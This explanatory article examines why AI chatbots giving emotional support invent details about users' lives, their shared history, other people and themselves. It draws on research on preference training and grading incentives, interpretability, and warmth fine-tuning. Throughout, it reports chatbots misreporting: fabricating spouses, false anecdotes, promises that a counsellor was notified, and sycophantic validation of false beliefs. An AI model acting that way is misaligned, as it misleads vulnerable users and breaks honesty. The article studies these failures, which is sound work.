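# Invented Details in Emotional Support from AI Chatbots: Causes, Frequency and Effects on Trust

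## What counts as an invented detail in emotional support?

An invented detail is a statement about a particular situation that has no basis in anything the user wrote or the chatbot looked up. It may be about the user's life, an earlier conversation, another person, the chatbot itself or the help available. These details are often plausible, and the replies containing them are often kind. For example, if a user mentions a bad day, the chatbot might offer sympathy about a quarrel with a husband, even though the user mentioned neither a quarrel nor a husband.

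Today's chatbots produce their replies with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes ELIZA, an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that used fixed rules to pick key words out of the user's text and turn them into open-ended questions. Its replies therefore contained little beyond the user's own words. A language model composes new sentences, which can contain people and events that the user never mentioned. Researchers use the term hallucination for content that a model presents as fact without support in what the user told it, in what it looked up or in what is true. An invented detail is a hallucination about a particular situation. Content is grounded when a reader can trace it to something the user said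 or to information the chatbot retrieved.

People take their distress to three kinds of chatbot. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT handle many tasks, including support. Developers build or market mental-health chatbots to help with psychological problems, and companion chatbots such as Replika act as a friend or partner. General-purpose chatbots have by far the most users. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026, 44% used ChatGPT, while about one in ten or fewer used Character.AI, a service for talking to customisable characters (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

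One in ten adults in that survey used chatbots for emotional support. About half of adults do not use chatbots at all, so this is roughly one in five chatbot users. Such use is more common among young people. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the share at 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, about 8.2 million people, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The share is also higher when the question is broader. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental-health help.

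Emotional support, in which one party tries to ease another's distress, can be affective or instrumental. Affective support conveys care and understanding, while instrumental support gives practical help, such as advice or a place to go. Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *TEA-Bench*, a test for emotional support chatbots, because the two kinds make different demands on facts. A chatbot can express sympathy with language alone, but it cannot recommend a quiet park within walking distance unless it knows where the user is. They add that caring replies often assume details about the user's circumstances that nobody gave the model, and that this damages credibility. Their experiments measured how often these assumptions occur, but the damage to credibility is closer to a premise, because the simulated users were instructed to express doubt whenever a detector flagged a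 hallucination.

### Six replies to one message

Suppose a user opens a first conversation with "I had a terrible day at work and I can't face going home." From this message, we know only that the user has a job, the day went badly, and going home feels impossible. It contains no mention of a boss, partner, cause or city. The replies below are illustrations, not chatbot output, with the invented details in bold.

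The most obvious inventions concern the user's circumstances:

> "That sounds exhausting. After **another row with your manager**, walking in to **your husband and the kids** must feel like a second shift."

The reply's sympathy fits the user's message, but its details about the user's life don't come from that message. Even the word "another" adds a history of rows. Tan, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological First Aid by AI*, found real cases of this when they gave disaster scenarios to ChatGPT-4 and Gemini in March 2024. Gemini made up names for characters and assumed wrong locations. Both models are long out of date, so these cases illustrate the problem but don't show how often it happens now.

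Other inventions concern the shared history of user and chatbot:

> "I'm so sorry. **You were dreading today when we talked on Tuesday**, and **you got through it last time**."

If a chatbot mentions a conversation from Tuesday when it is talking to a user for the first time, it has invented that detail. If the chatbot has notes from earlier sessions, the same remark could be accurate, but someone reading only today's exchange couldn't tell whether it was.

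Then there are other people's motives and diagnoses:

> "None of this is your fault. **Your boss is jealous of you**, and **your partner is a narcissist**."

This reply invents a boss and a partner, then calls the boss jealous and the partner a narcissist. Even if the user had mentioned both people, the jealousy and the narcissism would still be inventions, because a user's account of a bad day does not show what the boss was thinking, and one side of a story cannot support a psychiatric label. Since a single reply can contain more than one category of invention, it makes more sense to sort details than whole replies.

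A chatbot can also produce false statements about itself, about its experiences, its credentials or its actions:

> "I know the feeling. **When I worked in an office I used to sit in my car for an hour** before driving home. **I've let one of our counsellors know** and **she'll message you tonight**."

The anecdote about an office job is false whoever receives it, because no language model has had one. The promise could be true if a company employed counsellors and connected them to the chatbot. Tan and colleagues quote ChatGPT-4 output that assures a woman whose husband was missing after an explosion that "we will let you know immediately." They present the line as a good example of transparent communication, and it is one in a role-play about a hospital volunteer. If a chatbot with no staff to keep that promise sent the same line to a real person, it would be an invented action.

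Invented credentials can become a legal matter. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State asks a court to stop Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, from what the department alleges is the unlawful practice of medicine. The statute bars anyone without a licence from practising or offering to practise medicine. So far these are only allegations.

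Details that a chatbot invents about itself are also easy to miss in testing. The detector in *TEA-Bench* excludes storytelling and pure emotional support, so it would not count the anecdote about the car against a model. Stock phrases such as "I'm here for you" raise a separate question about simulated feeling.

The remaining inventions concern clinical facts and sources of help:

> "Dreading home after work is **the first stage of clinical burnout** and **usually passes within two weeks**. **The Harbour Street walk-in centre is open until ten tonight**."

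Here the invented detail is in the instrumental part of the reply, and the user may act on it by waiting two weeks or travelling to a place that does not exist. Tan and colleagues saw a milder version in Gemini's replies, which offered support services found only in the United States although the scenario did not place the user there.

A warm reply does not need any of this:

> "I'm sorry. That sounds like a really hard day, and now going home feels like too much as well. What happened at work? And are you mostly worn out, or is something at home worrying you?"

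Everything in it either comes from the message or is part of a question. The last question matters for more than accuracy, because "I can't face going home" might come from a tired parent or from someone who is afraid of the person waiting there. The reply about the husband and the kids assumes the tired parent. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) counts follow-up questions among the ways an expert listener builds shared understanding with a speaker. The paper uses "grounding" to mean that shared understanding rather than traceability, but follow-up questions help with both, because they let a chatbot obtain facts it would otherwise have to make up.

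### A guess and an assertion

Counsellors often go beyond what clients have told them, and good ones do so deliberately. In motivational interviewing, a counselling style that began in addiction treatment, they do this through reflective listening, which means telling clients what they seem to mean. A simple reflection restates the client's words. In a complex reflection, according to *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections*, the counsellor infers or guesses at something relevant, which invites the client to continue.

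Resnicow and McMaster (2012), in *Motivational Interviewing*, describe reflective listening as a form of hypothesis testing. Each reflection has an unspoken preface, "If I heard you correctly, this is what I think you are saying." Deeper reflections guess the next sentence of the client's story. When the guess is wrong, the client corrects it and often becomes clearer in doing so. Practitioners call this a "foul tip", a miss that still moves the conversation forward.

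A counsellor might try replying to the example message with "Home isn't somewhere you can rest tonight." The user never wrote that, and it may be wrong. The user could then answer, "No, home's fine, I just can't talk to anyone," and both would understand the situation better.

Grammar doesn't reliably distinguish a legitimate guess from an invented detail. Resnicow and McMaster observe that beginners tend to open with "It sounds like" and that more skilled counsellors often leave it off. *Cross-cultural adaptation of motivational interviewing for use in rural Nepal* recommends phrasing reflections as statements rather than questions. A plain statement can therefore be a legitimate guess. Hedging also doesn't prevent invention. "It sounds like your husband will be angry" is tentative about the anger but assumes there is a husband, which is an invention if the user never mentioned one.

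The content of a counsellor's guess seems to matter more than its phrasing. Reflections mostly concern feelings, meanings and where the client's thinking is heading, and they build on facts the client has already supplied. Resnicow and McMaster describe a happily married woman who has nobody to exercise with. The counsellor guesses that exercising with her husband is not the answer. This is a bold guess about something she left out, but she had already mentioned her husband.

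A counsellor who offers a tentative guess must also be open to correction and drop the guess when the client rejects it. So a tentative guess is an interpretation that the user can freely reject, while an assertion treats an unstated fact as settled. Readers will still disagree about some sentences, such as "You've been carrying this for a while", which is a guess about a feeling but also, strictly, a claim about how long it has lasted.

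### Sycophancy and the psychiatric sense of hallucination

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Diel and colleagues list it separately from hallucination among the risks of chatbots, and the example message shows why. "You're right, don't go home" agrees with the user, possibly wrongly, but contains no invented fact, whereas "Don't go home, **he'll only start on you again**" does. The two faults can reinforce each other, most easily when the subject is other people's motives. If a user suspects that colleagues are plotting, the chatbot may agree and then invent evidence for it.

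In psychiatry, "hallucination" has long meant a false perception, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. A discussion of mental health should keep this meaning separate from the one used for AI. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model's errors involve no perception, and they prefer to compare them with confabulation, in which patients with severe memory impairment, as in dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, sometimes fill gaps with plausible false memories without intending to deceive. They limit the comparison to outward behaviour because the mechanisms differ.

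*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the same question yields different answers on different runs. An invented husband who appeared on every run would not meet that definition. "Hallucination" remains the usual word in computer science, where it does not refer to the user's mental health.

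### Ungrounded and false

If a reply mentions a husband the user never mentioned, and the user happens to have one, the detail is ungrounded but true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates the two ideas, using "faithfulness" for consistency with a given source and "factuality" for agreement with the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how "hallucination" first meant output without support in the input and came to include output that is wrong. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for keeping the two apart.

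*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) shows where the choice between two labeling rules changes the result. One rule flags an answer if any claim lacks support in a reference text. The other flags an answer only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific factual claim that is untrue. The table applies both rules to the example, with the user's message as the reference.

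| Reply | The user's actual life | Flagged as unsupported? | Flagged as untrue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You had a terrible day." | As the message describes | No | No |
| "I'm glad work went well." | As the message describes | Yes | Yes |
| "You had a terrible day, and your husband is waiting." | Lives alone | Yes | Yes |
| "You had a terrible day, and your husband is waiting." | Has a husband, who is waiting | Yes | No |

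The rules differ only on lucky guesses. For details of a user's life, the stricter rule, which counts a lucky guess as an invented detail, is the sensible one, because nothing in the conversation gave the model the fact, and the same reply could easily be wrong for the next person who typed the same message.

General knowledge needs to be checked against the facts rather than the conversation. A correct statement about burnout may come entirely from the model's training, and few people would call it invented. An answer can also be grounded in a source but false, for example when a chatbot takes a clinic's opening hours from an outdated page.

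The distinction also limits what testers can find out. A transcript shows whether the user mentioned a husband, but only the user or someone close to them can check whether he exists. Someone close may not know about the conversation. In RAND's survey, 63% of the young people who talked to a chatbot about their troubles had told nobody about it.

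## Why do language models state things about users that they were never told?

When "I had a terrible day at work and I can't face going home" opens a conversation, the language model receives those words and whatever general instructions the developer has placed before them. Many different home lives could lie behind the sentence. If z stands for any one of them, the probability of a particular reply is a weighted average over them all:

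P(reply | message) = Σ P(z | message) · P(reply | message, z)

The sum runs over every possible situation z. The first factor is the probability of that situation given the message. The second is the probability that someone who knew the situation would write this reply. The equation is ordinary probability theory, and it describes what a perfect predictor of human replies would do if it had the message but didn't have the user's situation. It doesn't imply that a model keeps a list of situations. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use the same sum for machines that learn by imitating an expert who had information the machine lacks.

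### From three possible homes to one husband

Suppose that half of the people who send this message have a partner at home, 30% live alone and 20% care for a relative. Suppose too that a friend who knew the sender's situation would mention it in 60% of replies and offer only sympathy in the other 40%. (These figures are made up for the example.) A reply then has a 30% chance of mentioning a partner (0.5 × 0.6), an 18% chance of mentioning living alone, a 12% chance of mentioning care for a relative and a 40% chance of offering only sympathy.

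A model writes by sampling, which means picking each next word at random in proportion to its probability, so the user never sees the weighted average itself. After "walking in to your", the next word might be "husband" or "mother", but the model has to pick one, and the rest of the sentence has to fit that choice. Ortega and colleagues show that sampling from the weighted average gives the same result as drawing one situation at random and then writing as somebody who knew it to be true.

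The draw uses no information about the user beyond the message, so the chance that it matches the user's real situation is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The other 62% of replies that mention home would be wrong, or 37% of all replies. A model that always chose the most likely situation would be right more often, but it would still refer to a partner that half of these users don't have.

A model's early guess also distorts what comes after it. Ortega and colleagues explain this with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model then learns from records of the expert's choices and winnings, which leave out what the expert knew. In those records, the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the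 true chance is one half. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if someone who knew had made it.

The same thing can happen with the husband. Before the reply, the probability that the user has a partner is 0.5. When people who know each other write "your husband", there almost always is one, so a model that treats its own words like anyone else's raises the probability to nearly 1 after writing the phrase. Its next sentence may describe him cooking dinner. The probability should still be 0.5, because the user has provided no new information.

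The mathematical remedy is to treat the user's words as evidence and the model's own words as actions, which provide no evidence about the user's unstated circumstances. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls the error "auto-suggestive delusion" and argues that further training can remove it without much computation, provided the training reflects what the model can actually observe. Neither paper deals with emotional support.

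### What friends leave unsaid

The formula assumes that the model imitates someone who knows the user's situation. This is reasonable for comforting messages, because people who comfort each other are often friends or relatives. They share what linguists call common ground, the knowledge that both sides of a conversation take as given and so don't need to mention. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), common ground includes at least the physical facts of the moment, such as that it is dawn or that Fred is there.

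A woman might comfort her sister by texting, "Let Dan do the kids tonight and ring me when they're asleep." Every detail has a basis because both sisters know Dan, but a model trained on the exchange has only the text, which never introduces him or the children. After training on many such examples, a model's best prediction of a comforting message will often include people whom the earlier text never mentioned.

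Invented people tend to appear in presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "It sounds like your husband will be angry" presupposes that the user has a husband. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) warns that presuppositions can easily introduce misinformation into the common ground, which is what both speakers treat as shared knowledge. To prevent this, the user has to interrupt and dispute something the chatbot never openly claimed, which is a lot to ask of a person in distress.

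This account of the training data is an inference from a mathematical result about imitation and a familiar fact about conversation. None of these papers traces an invented husband to particular training examples. One could test the account by training one model on messages between friends and another on conversations between strangers, such as crisis-line transcripts, and counting the relatives each invents in its replies.

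### Why later training leaves some guesses in place

Before releasing a raw text predictor, developers fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, which corrects some of the guessing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Without chat formatting, the model completed the sentence with "pickleball". When the researchers asked the question as a chat user would, the response was an apology and a statement that it had no definite record of him.

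Telling a language model not to guess does not always stop it from guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation has two parts. First, they expect the raw predictor to make errors even if every document in its training data is true, because writing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. They prove that, roughly, a model's rate of written errors is at least twice its rate of mistakes in a test of telling valid statements from random errors. A model can't reliably pass such a test on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the raw model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala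 had derived this bound earlier, for models without user prompts, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

The second part explains that the errors survive fine-tuning because developers compare models on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A guess with a 50% chance of being right then earns half a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, the same score as "I don't know".

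| Answer | Average score, no penalty | Wrong answers cost 1 point | Wrong answers cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess with a 50% chance of being right | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Guess with a 30% chance of being right | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They propose that each question should include a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 50% gives the one-point penalty in the table, and 75% gives the three-point penalty.

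### Conversation without an answer key

The argument about grading doesn't apply directly to an invented husband. Kalai and colleagues assume that a judge can identify an error from the prompt and the response alone. They acknowledge that some errors don't fit, such as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. They leave such hidden context to future work, and a user's home life is hidden context of the same kind.

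No benchmark holds the right answer to "I can't face going home," so replies have to be judged in some other way. According to *What Users Cannot See* (2026), evaluations of supportive dialogue emphasise qualities such as empathy, helpfulness and user preference. Much of the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot also relies on preferences. A person or another model picks the better of two replies, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to write more like the chosen ones.

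If a reply mentions a husband the user never mentioned, raters can't check whether he exists, so they can penalise the reply only for including an unsupported detail. Suppose that a reply gains one point for sounding specific and personal, and loses c points if the rater notices an unsupported detail, which happens with probability q. Inventing details then raises the average score whenever q × c is less than 1. If raters notice one invention in four, the penalty has to exceed four points for inventing to lower the average score. This extends the argument about benchmarks, and it depends on how much raters like specific replies and how closely they check them.

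There is some indirect evidence that they do like them. The one benchmark among the ten that gave partial credit for uncertainty, WildBench, has a language model grade open-ended answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and Kalai and colleagues note that its instructions may place "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, cite research in which users gave higher ratings to replies that explained their feelings for them, and came away more certain of the explanation. But an explanation of a feeling is not an invented relative. The decisive experiment would have people choose between two replies that differ only in one invented detail, and none of these studies ran it. (Training a chatbot to sound warm is a separate pressure, with experiments of its own.)

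### How rarely models ask

A model that lacks a fact about the user can ask for it. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, by Omar Shaikh and colleagues at Stanford, measured how often models did so in 2023. They took 100 online emotional support conversations between crowdworkers from a collection called ESConv, 100 conversations from English lessons and 100 from appeals for charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. They then used GPT-4 to sort the human and machine messages by whether they contained a follow-up question, a request for clarification or simply an acknowledgment of what the other person had written.

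The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain attempts to establish shared understanding, such as follow-up questions or requests for clarification. In the emotional support conversations, follow-up questions made up 27.9% of the human supporters' messages and 10.8% of the model's. People asked for clarification in about 3% of messages, and the model never did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the human supporters about when to follow up was 0.12, compared with 0.36 between two humans. When instructed to ask more questions, the model asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its messages, above the human rate, but agreement rose only to 0.26.

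*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* also contains the best evidence that preference training is partly responsible. The researchers trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, first to imitate example chats and then on preference data, testing it along the way. Imitation had no measurable effect on the model's agreement with human supporters, but preference training reduced it, and the agreement kept falling as that training continued. This may be because 18.35% of the losing replies in the preference data contained a question, compared with 13.77% of the winning ones. Those preferences were synthetic, but models trained on real human feedback showed a similar decline.

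Preference training can also discourage guessing. In *It Depends* (2025), a model given sentences in which a word could refer to more than one thing tried to answer more than 90% of the time. After preference training on this task, the share of correct responses, which include hedges and requests for clarification, rose from 13% to 96% in the main test. This shows that preference training doesn't inherently encourage guessing, and that its effect depends on which replies are preferred in the comparisons. However, the task is much narrower than comforting someone, and training on real support dialogues may not work as well.

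Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) later studied real chat logs instead of simulations. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* analyses conversations with OpenAI's models from a public collection and conversations from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It reports that the models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. However, these ratios compare assistants with users, whose roles in a conversation differ. In a third collection, humans playing the assistant clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models. A more telling difference is that models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

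Shaikh and colleagues also used the logs to build a test of 1,740 opening messages. A good assistant should ask something before answering some of them, such as a user's complaint that a friend doesn't want to help. Models at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took the appropriate initiative in only 2.2% of such cases. When no question was needed, they correctly asked none 96% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, did no better overall than the others.

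*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people giving and following building instructions rarely asked directly about ambiguous wording, while language models sometimes did. Therapists, however, asked for more detail than chatbots did in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025). The study had 17 licensed therapists respond to two scripted scenarios and gave the same scripts to chatbots in May 2024. Therapists asked for concrete elaboration 6.6 times on average, compared with 3.4 for the chatbots. The chatbots made more suggestions, averaging 7.4 to the therapists' 3.0, and their replies were more than three times as long.

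The most recent figures come from June 2026, when Notsu and colleagues collected 162 replies to 54 simulated messages about everyday distress. Two-thirds of the replies interpreted the user's experience, and 35% asked a question or invited the user to explore it. In 32%, the model named an emotion that the user had not. Such naming can be a legitimate guess, so these figures don't measure how often models invent details. The study also had no human supporters for comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 invited exploration in about two-thirds of its replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro in fewer than one in ten, which suggests that how often a model asks depends largely on how its developers train it.

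### Signals of not knowing

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, suggests that a model can register some kinds of missing information even if it rarely asks about them. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found patterns of activity that reflect whether a model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about. These patterns affect whether the chat version of the model refuses to answer. They were present before fine-tuning, which seems to have given them this new role.

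In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of components they labeled "can't answer" appears to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other components that suppress this group, and the model answers. When the researchers artificially activated those other components for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name that doesn't normally activate them, the model said he played a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

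The mechanism can also fail without intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Recognising his name seems to have partly suppressed the model's refusal, even though it lacked the information to answer. The researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they had to alter the components unusually strongly to change the model's behaviour.

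This mechanism may not stop a model from inventing a husband. The user in the example didn't ask a question that the model could decline to answer, or mention an unfamiliar name that could trigger the mechanism. The model adds the husband as background in a kind sentence. This is conjecture, since these experiments all concerned public facts.

Research on incomplete questions is closer to the user's case. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that lacked context such as a time or a place. The researchers trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to distinguish these from complete questions using only a model's internal activity. On three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes were right 91% to 97% of the time, and a handful of neurons carried most of the signal. Yet the models often answered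 anyway. When the researchers altered the activity of those neurons, the models became more likely to decline or ask for clarification.

If the result holds generally, a model can carry a signal that information is missing and still write as if it weren't. But the probes may be detecting differences in length or wording rather than missing information. *FinInteract* (2026) ran a related experiment on four of Alibaba's Qwen models with ambiguous questions about finance, and cautions that adding the missing context also makes a question longer and changes its vocabulary. The same doubt applies to Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because their complete questions contain context that the incomplete ones lack. Their alterations don't fully remove this doubt. They derived them partly from prompts that the model had already declined or queried, so the alterations may have strengthened a general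 tendency to decline.

*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is more sceptical, concluding that a model's internal states reflect patterns of recalling knowledge and don't encode whether a statement is true. The Karpathy case fits that view, since familiarity was enough for the model to give a false answer. On invented details, the two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. A signal that the conversation lacks a fact would be useful even if the model had no internal marker of truth, because whether the user mentioned a husband can be checked in the text of the conversation.

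### Two users, one message

Even a perfect model could not infer some facts about a user. Suppose two strangers open a conversation with the same message, but one has a husband at home and the other lives alone. The model receives the same input from both, so it is equally likely to mention a husband to each. If it always mentions one, it will be wrong every time about the person who lives alone. More training data and better reasoning don't help, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two people.

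Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) make a related argument in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* about whether users' own statements are true. In their example, a person writes that a cartel is after them, which could be a real emergency or a paranoid delusion. To tell which, the model would need to know the person's usual state of mind, their history and what is happening around them. A psychiatrist in the room could also observe the person's face, voice and manner, which are missing from text.

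A model can infer more about a user from a longer message. Real messages are often longer than the example, and their wording gives clues about the user's age, household and mood. A better model could use these clues to raise its confidence that a user has a partner from 50% to 90%. It would then be wrong about one user in ten, and those users would have no warning, because the reply would sound as sure as a correct one. Notes from earlier conversations can supply some missing facts, but they also introduce errors.

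Garcia and colleagues regard hallucination as an unavoidable feature of language models. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is inevitable only in base models that developers have fitted closely to text. They note that a system which answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Their position is more convincing for details of a user's life, because a model can ask who is at home when it cannot work that out from that one message.

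## Does training a chatbot to be warm make it less accurate?

In the main experiment on this question, five language models gave more wrong answers after researchers trained them to sound warm. Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, enough to take a model from 20% wrong answers to about 27%. A later study found that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, with no change of tone, can also lower scores, so the warmth itself may not have caused the errors. Both studies used factual questions with known answers, and neither counted invented details about users.

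### Friendlier rewrites of the same answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 chatbot replies in these conversations to sound warmer without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o and four open models, Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. On an automatic measure, the new versions wrote more like a friend than a stranger, and human raters also judged them to be warmer.

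Each model answered the same questions before and after this training: 500 trivia questions, 500 that invite a common misconception, 500 from medical exams and 125 about conspiracy theories and similar disinformation. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on the misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, includes an example from the warm Mistral-Small. Asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, it replied that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea.

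The researchers also put personal remarks, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately," before the questions. When the remark expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Admiration for the chatbot narrowed it to 5.24 points, and anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference. Another set of tests measured sycophancy by having the user state a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these tests was 11 points higher than the originals'.

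### How an average of 7 becomes "+10 to +30"

The abstract gives the increase in errors as "+10 to +30 percentage points", but this range describes the worse cases. The average is 7.43 points. The detailed results in the 2025 version list the gap for each model in 18 situations, which cover nine kinds of remark (counting no remark as one), each with and without a false belief. About a third of these gaps are 10 points or more, and nearly all of the large ones are for Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. The largest is 27.5 points.

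The table shows how many more wrong answers each warm model gave than its original, in percentage points.

| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
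| Simple average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The simple averages differ slightly from the published 7.43 and 11.9, which come from a regression that adjusts for the model and the question set. The published 11 for false beliefs also covers questions with every kind of remark, while the third column covers only questions without a remark.

Warm models did worse on average when users were sad, but the effect varied across the five models. The accuracy gap widened for both Llama models and Qwen-32B, and shrank for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, the only proprietary model in the test.

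Writing for a general audience, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate" and 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. The first figure is close to the worst case in the table. The second is a relative increase. The original models gave wrong answers to about a quarter of the questions that included a false belief, and the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher, which is an increase of roughly 40%.

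### Training the same models to be cold

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length still left an accuracy gap of 6.99 points.

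In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Qwen-32B stayed within 1.4 points of its original accuracy in all 18 situations, and Llama-70B improved by 4 to 8 points. This suggests that fine-tuning on these conversations isn't harmful in itself, since the cold models should otherwise have got worse too.

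The researchers also tried telling models to be warm instead of training them to be. The effect was weaker and less consistent. On questions without any remark, the instruction lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by about 4 points and raised Llama-70B's by about 4.

### The same conversations with no change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that a model trained on cold rewrites is not a neutral comparison, because its training conversations were also altered. They wanted a comparison with a model fine-tuned on the original conversations. They suspect that the drop in accuracy comes from distribution shift, a difference between the training material and what the tests require. Long, casual chats are poor practice for short factual questions, and a model may lose some of its skill at answering such questions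 while learning to chat.

They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version kept the original replies, and a second used warm rewrites. A third used an adaptive tone: direct for facts and mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional on medicine and safety, and warm for emotional messages. The table gives percentage scores for Llama-3.1-8B, the only model both research groups fine-tuned.

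| Test | Before fine-tuning | No change of tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 66 | 64 | 60 | 59 |
| Common misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 | 68 |
| Medical exam | 59 | 57 | 56 | 61 |
| School mathematics | 39 | 25 | 41 | 30 |
| Honesty under pressure | 50 | 34 | 42 | 70 |

The last test, of honesty, checks whether a model pushed to promote a false claim contradicts what it says when asked plainly. Neutral fine-tuning lowered Llama's score on misconceptions by 9 points, as much as warm fine-tuning did. It lowered scores by 14 points on mathematics and 16 on honesty, where the warm version did better. Warmth seemed to add a noticeable loss, of 4 points, only on trivia.

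The other two models, Qwen3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, had similar results. Both studies include tests of trivia, misconceptions and medical exam questions, which gives nine comparisons between warm and neutral training across the three models. Accuracy was lower with warm training in four, higher in four and equal in one, and the average difference was less than half a point. On these tests, nearly all the loss of accuracy therefore came from the fine-tuning rather than the warm tone.

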